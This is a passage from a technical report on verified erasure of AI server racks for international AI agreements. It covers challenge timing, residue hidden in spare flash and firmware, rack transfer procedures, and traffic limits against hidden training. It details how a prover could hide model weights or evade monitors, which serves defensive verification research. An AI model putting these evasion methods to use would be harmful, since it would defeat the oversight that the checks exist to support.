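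The challenges themselves take little time. For small devices, Bursuc and colleagues estimate about 10 seconds for 128 timed rounds over Bluetooth. On a server with a 1-millisecond deadline for each round, 10,000 rounds in sequence would take at most 10 seconds.

Computing the correct answers takes longer, and samdorey calls this the slow part of the challenge phase. If one graph covered the entire 130 GiB, a verifier with the same processor as the prover would also need 61 hours. If the 130 GiB is split into chunks with separate graphs, the verifier recomputes only the graphs it asks about.

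Each graph takes one core just under a second to compute, so 10,000 challenges take about two and a half hours on one core, or less than five minutes on 32 cores. A pod of 100 trays would take a hundred times as long, or nearly eight hours on a 32-core server. But the verifier chooses the seed, so it can calculate the answers while the trays are filling their memory, or days earlier, as long as it keeps the seed and its choice of locations secret until it needs them.

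With a streamed fill this cost almost disappears, because the verifier can regenerate single blocks.

### Which figures apply to a tray and which to a rack

The estimates above cover machines of very different sizes. This table sorts the published ones and separates measurements from calculations.

| Figure | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,900 MB of memory and a whole SSD cleared | One Raspberry Pi 5 | Measured |
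| 40.9 million hashes a second | The AMD processor | Measured |
| 1 hour 35 minutes for 1 TB | One SSD | Measured |
| 61 hours for 130 GiB | One large graph | Calculated from the hash rate |
| 43 minutes | HBM and DRAM of one GB200 tray | Scaled up from the H200 machine |
| Over 24 hours | Data disks of one GB200 tray | Scaled up from one SSD |
| 2 to 3 hours for 500 TB | One rack on one 400 Gb/s link | Calculated from the link speed |
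| Tens of minutes | HBM and DRAM of a whole pod | Cankaya's estimate |

The 24-hour figure appears to be the time for one tray, though some readers take it as the time for a rack. samdorey gives it for "a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage", which matches the 15.36 TB of data disks in one tray. A rack of 18 trays has about 276 TB of data disks, and filling those one after another at the test drive's speed would take 19 days.

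The two readings may give the same answer. If all 18 trays fill their own disks at the same time, the rack finishes when the slowest tray does, so it also takes about a day. The 43-minute figure also holds when trays work in parallel, which is why Cankaya can give tens of minutes for a pod of several hundred GPUs. Streaming can take longer for a rack than for a single tray, because trays that share a link also share its bandwidth.

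These figures exclude the time needed to restart the machine. The tray has to boot into the wiping system, and then load its normal operating system and its next model. samdorey has yet to work out how best to deliver wiping systems to large servers, or how to fit the GPU drivers into a small wiping system.

### Proposals for a faster wipe

Cutting the power is the simplest way to shorten the wipe for HBM and DRAM, though it does not clear the disks. Leaving the rack off for several minutes, in case HBM decays slowly, would still be much quicker than a 43-minute wipe. The verifier would have to control the power supply itself, because a reboot may not cut power to the memory, and a command from the prover's own management system is poor evidence that the power went off. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 User Guide* gives separate procedures for cold and warm reboots, and a warm reboot usually leaves the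 memory powered. GIGABYTE's racks of this type have six power shelves, where the verifier could place its switches and meters.

Moving the disks out of the rack would remove the slowest part of the wipe. Each tray would then load its model over the network from a separate store. samdorey asks what such a data centre would look like but has not tested one. The Raspberry Pi prototype did start over the network, which shows that a machine can run the wipe without an operating system on its own disk. The change would probably suit trays that run finished models better than trays used for training, which use local disks to cache data and save temporary checkpoints. The verifier would also have to check what the separate store sends back after each wipe.

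samdorey also plans to look into "partial" or "cumulative" wipes, which would cover only part of each system at a time. A wipe of a quarter of the disks takes a quarter of the time, but the prover can move hidden data to the other three quarters first. The idea works better for space that the tray doesn't need. The prover could fill an unused disk once and leave the fill there. Later checks would then require only a few seconds of challenges, for as long as the fill stayed in place. The verifier would have to make these checks without warning. With a generated fill, a prover who knew the date of the next check could use the disk in the meantime and regenerate the data overnight. A streamed fill is safer here, since the prover can't regenerate it at all.

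The fastest proposal uses the network that connects GPUs in different racks during training. A few servers controlled by the verifier would join this network, pick a rack at random, fill it with noise and read samples back. If four 400 Gb/s cards connect each tray to the network, a rack can receive about 3.6 TB/s, enough to fill all its HBM and DRAM in under 10 seconds. The verifier's servers would probably send data more slowly. Three servers with four such cards each could send 600 GB/s and fill the rack's HBM and DRAM in about 50 seconds. A full wipe also includes the disks, which even at 4 GB/s each could write data only half as fast as the three servers could send it, so adding servers would not speed up the wipe.

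Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement. To prevent relaying, the prover would have to disconnect the chosen rack from everything except the verifier's servers. It would also be connecting a rival's machines to the fastest network in its data centre. It might accept this only if the link carried data only into the rack until the fill had overwritten everything worth stealing.

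## How much could stay hidden

A machine can pass an erasure proof and still hold old data, called the *residue*. Some of it may be in locations that the fill should have overwritten but the verifier never checked. Some may also be in storage that the fill never reached, such as a firmware chip or the spare cells of a flash disk. The verifier can reduce the first kind of residue as far as it likes by sending more challenges, but these reveal nothing about the second kind.

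### Locations the verifier never asks about

Suppose a prover keeps back a fraction *f* of the fill and uses the space for something else. A challenge to a random location hits the missing part with probability *f* and misses it with probability 1 − *f*. If the verifier sends *k* independent challenges, they all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of catching the prover is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

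When *f* is small, this chance reaches 95 per cent after about 3/*f* challenges. The table applies the formula to one GB200 tray, whose HBM, DRAM and disks together hold about 19 TB.

| Share of the fill kept back | Space this frees in a tray | Challenges for a 95% chance | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 TB | 29 | 0.03 seconds |
| 1% | 190 GB | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| 0.1% | 19 GB | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
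| 0.01% | 1.9 GB | 29,956 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005% | 0.95 GB | 59,914 | 1 minute |

Large models are therefore easy to find. A prover who hid 1 TB under the fill would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught after 56 challenges. Catching one who hid just 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 challenges, which is still practical. With a generated fill, the verifier could compute the answers in about 14 minutes on 32 cores.

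Sampling is a poor way to find hostile code. To find 4 MB of code in 19 TB, the verifier would need about 14 million challenges, which would take four hours and require it to recompute most of the fill. A buyer worried about such code would do better to stream the fill to the machine and have the machine send all of it back, as in Perito and Tsudik's simplest protocol.

The formula gives 66 challenges for the 90 per cent guarantee that Gil-Pons and colleagues reached with 71. The stricter assumptions of their formal proof probably account for the other five. In practice, a verifier should also allow for accidental errors, since one reply in 30,000 may arrive late or contain a flipped bit. Allowing one failure requires about 47,000 challenges for the same 95 per cent chance of detecting data hidden in 0.01 per cent of memory.

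The formula treats each label as either kept or missing. A cheater could instead drop one bit from each of many labels and guess it when asked, but this makes detection more likely. Dropping one bit from each of 256 labels frees as much space as dropping one whole label, but the cheater then fails half the time at 256 locations instead of every time at one.

A proof that covers every possible trick gives a weaker guarantee. For a streamed fill, the proof by Bursuc and colleagues does not rule out hiding one bit per 256-bit block, which comes to 74 GB on a tray. Larger blocks should reduce this amount. If the limit stays at one bit per block, 4 KB blocks would bring the total down to about 0.6 GB, and each block would take less than a tenth of a microsecond to send over a 400 Gb/s link. The proof for a generated fill does not rule out a cheater hiding far more by guessing, so a verifier who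 wants a proven limit near 0.01 per cent has to stream the data.

### How small the residue has to be

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is an essay about rules that would let data centres run AI models but not train them. A 1 GB model would take up about 0.005 per cent of the memory in a rack with 19.2 TB of HBM (100 GPUs with 192 GB each). To rule out hiding a model that small, the essay sets a rounded requirement that a wipe erase more than 99.99 per cent of the rack's memory. According to the essay, this may be impractical because verifiers know too little about developers' hardware and some memory is visible only to firmware. A later note in the essay is more hopeful about verification at short notice, but wiping is not one of the two methods it singles out.

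A limit in bytes would be more useful than a percentage. The 19.2 TB figure excludes DRAM and disks. A GB200 rack with its disks stores about 350 TB, and 1 GB is 0.0003 per cent of that. The verifier would need about a million challenges to find 1 GB hidden in a whole rack. The 18 trays could answer their shares in parallel in about a minute, but computing the correct answers would take the verifier's 32 cores nearly eight hours.

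The limit also has to apply to the combined storage of all the machines that can pool it after the wipe. If each tray keeps 1 GB, a pod of 100 trays keeps 100 GB, and the essay treats a model of that size as close to the frontier.

A prover that gets an approved model back after each wipe may not need to keep a whole model, either. It only has to preserve the changes from secret training. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, developers can compress such changes about a hundredfold. The changes to a 1 TB model might then take 10 GB, or less than 600 MB per tray when spread across the trays in a rack. A limit of 1 GB of residue per tray is therefore lenient for a verifier worried about hidden training.

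### Storage that the fill cannot reach

The next table estimates what a fill written by a tray's main processors would miss. Two of its figures come from Dell's *Statement of Volatility* (2021) for a different machine, the PowerEdge XE8545, and are a rough guide to the support chips on a GB200 tray.

| Where data could stay | Amount in one tray | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, drivers and working space | under 1 GiB (samdorey's target) | lost |
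| Registers and caches | 1 to 2 GB | lost |
| Working memory of two BlueField-3 network cards | 64 GB | lost |
| Flash on the two BlueField-3 cards | 336 GB | kept |
| Flash of the management controller | 8 GB on Dell's server | kept |
| Boot firmware and other small chips | about 100 MB on Dell's server | kept |
| Spare cells in the four data disks | about 1.1 TB, if 7% is spare | kept |

**The operating system and drivers.** The wiping program can't overwrite itself or the system software it needs to run. On the Raspberry Pi, samdorey wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB memory, leaving at most about 150 MB, or 7 per cent. A server needs more software than a Pi but has far more memory, so the share left unwiped should be much smaller. samdorey expects less than 1 GiB to remain if the wipe runs from a minimal Linux system. On a GB200 tray, 1 GiB is 0.06 per cent of the HBM and DRAM, and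 is just enough to hold the 1 GB model in the essay's estimate.

The verifier could shrink this area further by sending challenges to it as well. The verifier knows every byte of the Linux system it supplied, so it can check those bytes like any others. But program code compresses well, so a cheater could store a compressed copy and use the space saved.

Registers and caches are in use while the wiping program runs, and a prover could hide up to 2 GB in them until the challenges end. To prevent this, the verifier could have the tray fill its disks, cut the power for several minutes, restart the tray over the network, have it fill the HBM and DRAM, and only then begin challenging the disks, HBM and DRAM. The power cut erases the caches, the old HBM and DRAM contents and the network cards' working memory, but leaves the fill on the disks intact. Old data could then survive only in storage that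 retains data without power.

The verifier has to know the hardware before it relies on cutting the power to clear memory. The disk controller card in Dell's list has 4 GB of working memory and 8 GB of flash, and when the power fails, a circuit on the card copies the memory into the flash. Cutting the power to that server would therefore save the data that the verifier wanted to destroy.

**Firmware chips and management controllers.** On Dell's server, the boot firmware and several dozen minor parts hold about 100 MB in total, excluding an optional USB stick whose size varies. The management controller and the disk controller card each have 8 GB of flash, together enough for sixteen 1 GB models. Dell states that programs on the server cannot write to either store in normal operation, and describes much of the disk controller card's storage as "not visible to Host Processor".

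Some of these stores are hard to clear even for an honest owner. Dell warns that users cannot completely clear the management controller's 8 GB of flash on a different server, the PowerEdge XR12. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* lists programmable logic chips that an owner can erase only with a programmer, a bench tool that connects directly to the chip. Supermicro marks these chips as holding no user data. That is enough assurance for a seller who has used the server normally, but a verifier cannot infer from it what a hostile prover could have stored there.

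Rewriting the firmware is easier than erasing it. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists programmable logic, PCIe switches and all six power supplies among the DGX H100 parts whose firmware an owner can update. By default, the system skips any part whose firmware is already up to date, but a "ForceUpdate" setting makes it write the image anyway. A verifier could ask for a forced update of every part with a published image. But the management controller carries out these updates and reports on them, and it is one of the parts under suspicion.

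**Network cards and switches.** Each BlueField-3 card runs its own Linux, so the verifier could treat it as a separate machine, give it its own wiping program and fill, and challenge it at the same time as the tray. Newer hardware reduces the problem somewhat. The GB300 tray in GIGABYTE's brochure has one BlueField-3 card and four simpler ConnectX-8 network cards.

samdorey leaves open how to wipe the data centre's switches. A switch usually contains a small computer with its own memory and disk, so similar methods may work, but every machine connected to it loses its network during the wipe. For one tray on a bench, the switches don't matter because the verifier has already unplugged it from them.

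### Spare cells in flash disks

A flash disk contains more cells than the computer can use, because its controller needs room to move data and replace worn-out cells. Makers usually build disks from chips with capacities in powers of two, but label the disks in units based on powers of ten. A gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) is about 7 per cent larger than a gigabyte (10⁹ bytes), so a disk with one gibibyte of flash for every gigabyte on its label has about 7 per cent to spare. Many disks have more. The drive in Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, with 1,024 GB of flash for 900 GB of usable space, has nearly 14 per cent to spare.

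At 7 per cent, the 15.36 TB of data disks in a GB200 tray have another 1.1 TB of spare cells:

15.36 TB × 0.07 ≈ 1.08 TB

This is enough space for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, or two copies at half a byte. A verifier could fill every address on the tray's disks and receive a correct response to every challenge while the whole model remained in place.

Old data ends up in the spare cells of any disk in normal use, and a working sanitize command clears it. To keep a complete model there on purpose, the prover has to replace the software in the disk's controller with a version that stores the model in the spare cells and preserves it during a wipe. The seller of a used server is unlikely to be able to do this, but a government could, either by altering existing disks or by ordering modified ones from a domestic manufacturer.

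Estimates of how much space samdorey's method leaves unwiped differ widely because they assume different kinds of prover. samdorey expects less than 1 GiB to remain, which covers what the operating system and drivers need and assumes that the disks behave as sold. Some readers of the same results have concluded that a full wipe leaves more than 100 TB untouched in each rack. That figure, about 110 TB, counts spare flash that only a prover with modified disk controllers could use.

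Even for that prover, 110 TB looks high, because it means about 6 TB per tray, or 40 per cent of the capacity of the data disks. With 7 per cent spare, a rack of 18 trays would have about 19 TB of hidden flash, and with 14 per cent it would have about 38 TB. The estimate is more plausible if a rack holds 500 TB, samdorey's figure, because it would then require 22 per cent spare, which some disks designed for heavy writing have. A list of the exact disk models in the rack would narrow the range. But even 19 TB could hold 19 models with a trillion parameters each, so a check that has to leave less than 1 GB would still fail at the lower figure.

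Counting the flash chips gives only a rough upper limit on a disk's capacity, because the controller sets how many bits each cell stores. Storing four bits in cells sold as three-bit cells would add a third more space, but would also cause more errors and faster wear.

### Memory missing from the verifier's list

Trujillo-Rasua adopts a definition of erasure from Perito and Tsudik, under which the prover's memory must at some moment match a copy held by the verifier, and that copy must be as large as all the memory the prover can write to. The verifier therefore has to know the size of that memory in advance. In the protocol by Bursuc and colleagues, the verifier fixes the number and size of the blocks before the exchange begins. If the machine has 17 GB and the verifier believes it has 16 GB, a prover can fill 16 GB as instructed, pass every challenge and still have 1 GB free.

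Published capacities are not always precise enough to show how much memory could stay hidden. For the GPU in a GB300 rack, GIGABYTE gives 279 GB of HBM, while the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis gives 288 GB. The missing 9 GB may be reserved for error correction or repairs. If it exists and a prover could use it, the 72 GPUs in a rack would have 648 GB of hidden space, enough to store a trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter. HPE's figures for the GB300 board imply a similar gap in the DRAM, with 32 GB out of reach of ordinary software, or more than 1 TB per rack. Error correction probably uses this space too. Cutting the power clears both the HBM and the DRAM, so the hidden space matters mainly if the prover can copy data into it during the test and back out afterwards.

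A GPU's memory capacity can also change during its life. According to an NVIDIA advisory, diagnostics can permanently disable a faulty HBM channel on a Hopper GPU by blowing fuses, and the GPU keeps running on the remaining channels. Two GPUs of the same model may therefore have different amounts of usable memory, and a prover could blame a missing channel on such a repair. But the repair changes the hardware measurements that the attestation checks, so the GPU's signed report gives a verifier who trusts NVIDIA some evidence about the GPU's memory configuration.

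A prover might also add memory that appears on no list. A 1 TB microSD card measures 15 by 11 millimetres and could fit almost anywhere in a tray. Dell's list would not rule out such an addition, because even for an unaltered server it omits parts that the customer chooses, such as processors and storage controllers. Anyone who wants a full inventory has to assemble it from several documents and compare it with the actual machine.

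According to Cankaya, memory challenges can be used to prove a wipe only if the capacity is known. He says it is an open question what a prover could do with leftover flash capacity that no one can erase.

### Shrinking the residue

Minimal boot images are the easiest remedy and may be enough for the HBM and DRAM. With a small Linux system supplied by the verifier, a power cut before the final fill, and challenges that test the system's own code, the unchecked part of these memories could plausibly fall well below 1 GB. A smaller boot image would not reduce how much could be hidden in spare flash or the network cards.

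Removing the disks and loading each tray's models over the network eliminates the largest hiding place. The two BlueField-3 cards would still have 336 GB of flash. A fill could cover most of that, but it would miss about 24 GB if 7 per cent of this flash is also spare. To limit a prover who rewrites controller software to less than 1 GB of hidden data, the verifier would have to replace these cards with simpler ones and deal with the management controller's flash.

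The remaining option is to open some of the machines and inspect them. An inspector can compare the boards with a reference unit, count the memory chips, read the firmware with a chip programmer and read the raw flash of a disk. Cankaya proposes random inspections of some of the equipment in a monitored data centre. His plan does not let confidential data leave the facility, even in encrypted form. The flash's spare cells could contain the prover's legitimate secrets, so inspectors would have to read it on site.

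Opening a machine shows which parts are in it but much less about what they do, and Cankaya would not trust a rival's chips even after inspection. A chip's storage capacity is easier to check than its behaviour, because its size and type limit how much it can store, whatever its designers intended.

How well random inspection works depends on how much each altered machine can hide. Take a data centre with 1,000 trays and a prover who wants to keep 1 TB. With modified disks, one altered tray is enough. An inspector who opens 100 trays at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking it, and would need 29 such inspections, each with a new random selection, to reach 95 per cent. If the disks and BlueField-3 cards are removed and each tray has only 8 GB of management flash left, the prover has to alter 125 trays. Opening 23 trays at random then gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one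 altered tray.

Removing the disks also makes inspection much more effective, because it forces the prover to spread the data over many machines. Where the disks have to stay, a 10 per cent chance of detection may still deter a state with a lot to lose if caught. Under Cankaya's standard, it does so if a tenth of the loss exceeds what the state expects to gain from the hidden model.

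## What a verified wipe shows when a chip changes hands

A passed proof of secure erasure supports only the claim that the tested storage held the fill while the verifier was sending challenges. Trujillo-Rasua uses a definition of erasure that sets no condition on what the memory held before it matched the verifier's copy, or on what it will hold afterwards. Karvelas and Kiayias instead define success as the prover's inability to keep any part of its old memory intact. The two definitions are nearly equivalent if the fill covers every writable location, but on an AI server it never covers quite all of them.

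A verified wipe limits how much other data the storage could have held during the challenges. That limit depends on the number of challenges and how well the verifier isolated the machine. The operator can load anything as soon as the challenges end, so the result doesn't show what the storage holds afterward.

### What else people may want to conclude

The challenges test only how much a machine can store and how fast it answers, so a passed proof doesn't show that the hardware is unmodified. A tray with a hidden radio or a malicious circuit would pass as easily as a clean one. Someone has to inspect the parts to find such changes, and even inspection can miss some. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hardware trojan by changing only the doping of the silicon (the impurities that control how it conducts), without adding circuits or altering the layout. Such a change is almost impossible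 to find even with an electron microscope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design as an open research problem. An ordinary buyer can fall back on the maker's signed hardware report.

The proof also doesn't show that the machine is the one the prover declared, because any machine with the same memory would pass. A prover could have a spare rack wiped and shipped in place of the declared one, then use the declared rack for secret work while the records show that it has left. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that inspectors check each chip's serial number. Makers often burn this number into the chip, and an inspector can read it both electronically and on the part itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,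 2024) describes chips that prove their location remotely by how quickly they answer servers in known places. But anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

A verified wipe does not ensure lawful use after the transfer, since the new operator can load a forbidden model minutes after the wipe. Only controls at the destination can address this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches for the hardware, and three include licences that a chip's firmware checks offline.

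Showing that no other copies exist is much harder. The prover can copy a model elsewhere in seconds before the wipe, and the wipe then removes any trace of the copying from the machine. Shavit notes that people can copy a trained model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs. To rule out such copies, a verifier would need complete records of the traffic leaving the site since the model first existed, and confidence that nobody had carried a disk out. Scher and Thiergart see promise in strong security that keeps weights inside one closely monitored data centre.

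Even then, the verifier would be trying to show that no copies exist, which no single observation can prove, though finding one copy would disprove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the challenges of checking AI agreements. People who know about a copy may be a better source of evidence than any test of the machine. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers of verification, though they consider it unclear how well either works.

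Finally, a verifier may want to confirm that the machine never ran a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues split this kind of question into whether the declared uses followed the rules and whether there were any undeclared ones. Answering either requires evidence of what the machine did, and a wipe may destroy that evidence.

### Securing the record before the wipe

A record of past use might contain copies of a model's weights, as in Shavit's proposal. Firmware on an AI chip would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the weights in its HBM to long-term storage that the prover controls. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just before each copy.

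The firmware would also hash each snapshot. It would either store the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip would wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

The prover would also keep a *training transcript*, a record of the training run's settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints saved during training. When an inspector selected a chip, the prover would have to produce a transcript that leads to the weights in the snapshot. A small group of computers that both sides trust would then repeat short stretches of the training and check that each one ended close to the next checkpoint. The verifier would not see the weights or the data.

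The snapshots take up far more space than their hashes. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack would produce about 216 in 30 days. If each snapshot filled a GPU's 186 GB of HBM, they would take up about 40 TB, compared with about 7 KB for the hashes. Nobody can recover weights from a hash, so the verifier needs the snapshots and transcripts as well. If these are stored on the rack's own disks, wiping the disks leaves the verifier with hashes but no data to check against them. A wipe that also reached the chip's firmware storage would erase the hashes too.

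A prover could exploit this by selling incriminating chips before anyone inspected them. Shavit's method relies on random sampling. For a prover with 100,000 H100s, he calculates that a verifier would need 771 inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. At that rate, the verifier would inspect fewer than one chip in a hundred each year.

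A stricter limit requires more inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Shavit's formula then gives about 7,600 inspections a year, which would still leave more than nine in ten chips uninspected. The verifier could close this gap by reading the log of every chip that leaves a site. This would add little work, because someone has to handle the hardware at that point anyway.

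An honest prover has its own reasons to keep the record. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, and under Cankaya's scheme a prover who cannot produce a requested record fails the check outright. Cankaya's records cover network traffic rather than weights. To repeat a job from them, an auditor also needs the exact model, the type of hardware, the software versions, the way the job was split across chips, and the number of requests the chips processed together. Some of these details may exist only on a tray's boot disk.

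Keeping the record means keeping a copy of the model, because snapshots and checkpoints contain its weights. The verifier therefore can't demand both a complete record and proof that no copy remains. It can ask the prover to lock the copies in a store at the old site until the inspection is over and then wipe that store too. This would fit Cankaya's rule that confidential data stay on site.

Shavit presents his scheme as a design with unsolved problems. Researchers have already defeated earlier methods of checking training records, and many chips in use lack the security features the scheme needs. Firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. For a rack in use today, the record would probably be ordinary job logs and whatever network traffic the verifier had captured.

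### An invented example: one rack changes operator

Suppose a GB200 rack leaves a monitored training site for an operator in another country, who will use it to run finished models. Both countries belong to an agreement that limits training, and the agreement's verifier has access to both sites.

The verifier takes an inventory by comparing the serial numbers of the 72 GPUs with a registry and counting the parts that can store data, including 90 SSDs and 108 network cards. This protects the verifier against a substituted rack or a missing disk. One 3.84 TB data disk could hold three models with a trillion parameters each, at one byte per parameter. The recipient also learns exactly what should arrive.

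The verifier reads the hashes from the chips while the sender copies the snapshots, transcripts and job logs to storage that stays at the site. Copying 40 TB over a 400 Gb/s link takes about 13 minutes. The two sides then check a random sample of the copies against the hashes before the wipe erases the originals. This preserves the verifier's evidence and lets the sender answer later accusations.

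The sender unplugs every network cable except one link to the verifier's equipment. This protects the verifier against a sender who uses other machines to cheat. Making the link one-way until the fill is complete would protect the sender.

Wiping the rack means filling its memory and disks with about 350 TB of random data, which takes about two hours to stream over the link if the disks can keep up. The network cards and switch trays need separate wipes. The wipe protects the sender's secrets and limits the size of any hidden model that could leave with the rack. It protects the recipient less, because hostile code could survive in the firmware. The sender then turns off the power, which clears the HBM and DRAM but leaves the random data on the disks.

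Both parties watch as staff put numbered, tamper-evident seals on the trays and the crate. The seals help protect the recipient and the verifier against parts added in transit, and they protect the sender from being blamed for them. Cankaya would not rely on seals alone, so the crate also needs a guard or a camera.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. One GB200 rack far exceeds that limit, so the verifier needs to escort it during shipping. The chips have no power in the crate, so they can't report their location. Koopmanschap and Barten note that chips become easier to acquire illicitly, for example during transport, as the number needed for a violation falls.

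When the rack arrives, the recipient checks the seals and serial numbers, then challenges the fill left on the disks. Correct answers show that nothing new occupies the tested space. The recipient then reinstalls the firmware and wipes the rack again with its own random data, so it doesn't have to trust that the first verifier kept its seed secret. Within the storage it covers, the second wipe protects the recipient against code added before or during shipping. It also gives the verifier a known starting point at the new site. It doesn't benefit the sender, whose data was already removed by the first wipe.

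### Destroying the disks and shipping the boards

The sender could avoid most of this procedure by removing the disks, shredding them in front of an inspector, cutting the power, and shipping only the accelerators. On a GB200 tray, the practical unit to ship would be the Superchip board, which carries two GPUs, a Grace processor and their memory. Several days in transit without power should clear everything on the board except its firmware chips.

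| | Whole rack after a verified wipe | Superchip boards alone |
|---|---|---|
| Where a large model could travel | Spare flash, if the prover has altered the disk controllers | Only in storage added to the boards |
| Where hostile code could travel | Firmware, network cards, spare flash | Firmware on the boards |
| What the evidence relies on | Known capacity, isolation and timing | Counting parts and watching their destruction |
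| What the recipient must supply | Very little | Trays, disks, network cards, switches and cooling |

Shipping only the boards and shredding the disks is better than an erasure proof, and makes the proof unnecessary, for an inspector who wants to stop a model from leaving the site or a seller who only wants its own secrets gone. Engineers from rival sides can watch the shredding without trusting each other's chips.

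Removing only the SSDs and shipping the rest of each tray is less safe. The BlueField-3 network cards from three trays could together hold a 1 TB model in their flash, so they would have to come out as well.

The sender may not need to destroy the disks. If the inspector cares only about what leaves the site, the disks can stay there under monitoring, which also preserves any snapshots on them. Shredding makes more sense if the sender is closing the site or if its customers want their data destroyed. But shredding destroys the record of past use just as a wipe does, so the verifier still has to secure that record first.

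Shipping bare boards does not address the buyer's main worry, hostile firmware, which would travel with the boards. The inspector still needs serial numbers to identify the boards, records to show what they did before, and monitoring to show what they do next. An erasure proof remains useful when the disks are too valuable to discard, the recipient wants a working rack, or a machine changes purpose without leaving the building.

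### Moving, storing and reassigning chips in proposed agreements

The main studies of AI agreements cover where chips are more than what is stored on them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips, and one would gather chips into monitored facilities. None of their policy categories covers clearing memory or disks. But they group similar policies together, and one proposal alone lists up to a hundred, so a wiping measure could be hidden inside a broader category.

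Koopmanschap and Barten's outline would track every new AI chip from the factory to a controlled facility and deny transfers outside the system by default. Shavit's proposal centres on a directory of chip owners, which officials would update whenever someone resold or damaged a chip. If a prover reported that many of its chips had been lost or destroyed, an investigation would follow.

Scher and colleagues set out the most specific rules for transfers. Their draft would require countries to list their chips and move them into monitored facilities within 120 days. Transferring chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A verified wipe would fit easily into this procedure, since two weeks is more than enough time for one and inspectors could be there to send the challenges.

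Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips that stay where they are and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and colleagues would also keep hardware switched off and continuously checked if monitors can't establish what it is doing. Any old data on this switched-off hardware would mostly be on its disks.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a measure that would suit a rack moving from training to running finished models. A group of, for example, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links but have very little bandwidth to the outside. The group could send and receive text, but not the much larger updates needed to take part in a big training run. A wipe at the changeover would remove any training state left on the rack.

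Cankaya writes that a complete design must specify how to secure equipment at every stage of its life, but he does not yet give details. Koopmanschap and Barten consider technical feasibility but not legal questions. It remains to be checked whether any current export rule, data-protection law or detailed treaty text requires verified clearing. A company planning a transfer would need to know the rules in both countries, including any that require it to keep data. Shavit points out that regulators often make organisations keep records to prove that they followed the rules, and a company that wiped a rack too early could break such a requirement.

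## Repeated wipes as a check against hidden training

A single wipe clears a machine only at that moment, so some proposals for AI agreements would repeat the wipe on machines that the prover has declared for *inference* (running finished models). At set intervals, the prover would stop each machine, wipe it, answer the verifier's challenges, and reload only approved models. Training changes a model's weights a little at a time, so a machine that loses every unapproved change at each wipe can't build up progress from one wipe to the next, as long as the prover can't save the changes somewhere else.

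### Why wipes need a limit on traffic

On an ordinary data-centre network, a prover could copy 1 TB of changed weights to another building in 20 seconds before each wipe and fetch them back just as quickly afterwards. The verifier therefore has to limit how fast data can enter and leave the machine between wipes.

Inference can tolerate such a limit because it needs far less traffic than training. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model process different data and exchange *gradients*, the corrections to the weights, after every step. Copies that only answer customers don't need to communicate with each other. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 1.3 TB and a training step lasts roughly 10 seconds, so each copy has to exchange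 about 100 GB/s. A rack of 72 GPUs running the same model for customers needs about 1.4 MB/s.

In a test on two small servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers. Generating text sent about 10 KB/s, and generating images reached about 700 KB/s. A limit of 1 MB/s separated training from generation on this cluster, though a full rack generating images would need a higher limit.

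Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server trains its own copy of the model and the servers average their results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their monitor still detected the training because the averaging caused bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s. A prover could spread the bursts out, but at 1 MB/s, sending 100 GB would take about 28 hours. The monitor was ordinary software on the machines under test, which they say a dishonest prover could easily fake, so a rival state would want a separate device on the cable to enforce the limit.

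A traffic limit can't stop training that stays inside one rack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that separate parts of a large model could each train on a rack of 100 GPUs for about four days before they had to be merged. Daily wipes would interrupt that training. To keep a 3 GB model through a wipe, the prover would have to copy it out beforehand and back in afterwards, which would take more than eight hours each way at 100 KB/s. That would leave less than seven hours a day for training whose results could be kept.

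Daily wipes would also limit what one rack can achieve alone. If each of 100 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rack performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ a day, roughly 1 per cent of what GPT-3's training took in 2020. Repeating that training would therefore take three months, whereas the essay suggests that developers might train a model of about GPT-3's size on every such rack every few hours. Experiments with much smaller models would still fit between wipes, and their results are short enough to send out over any link.

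### Splitting the work between hidden and declared machines

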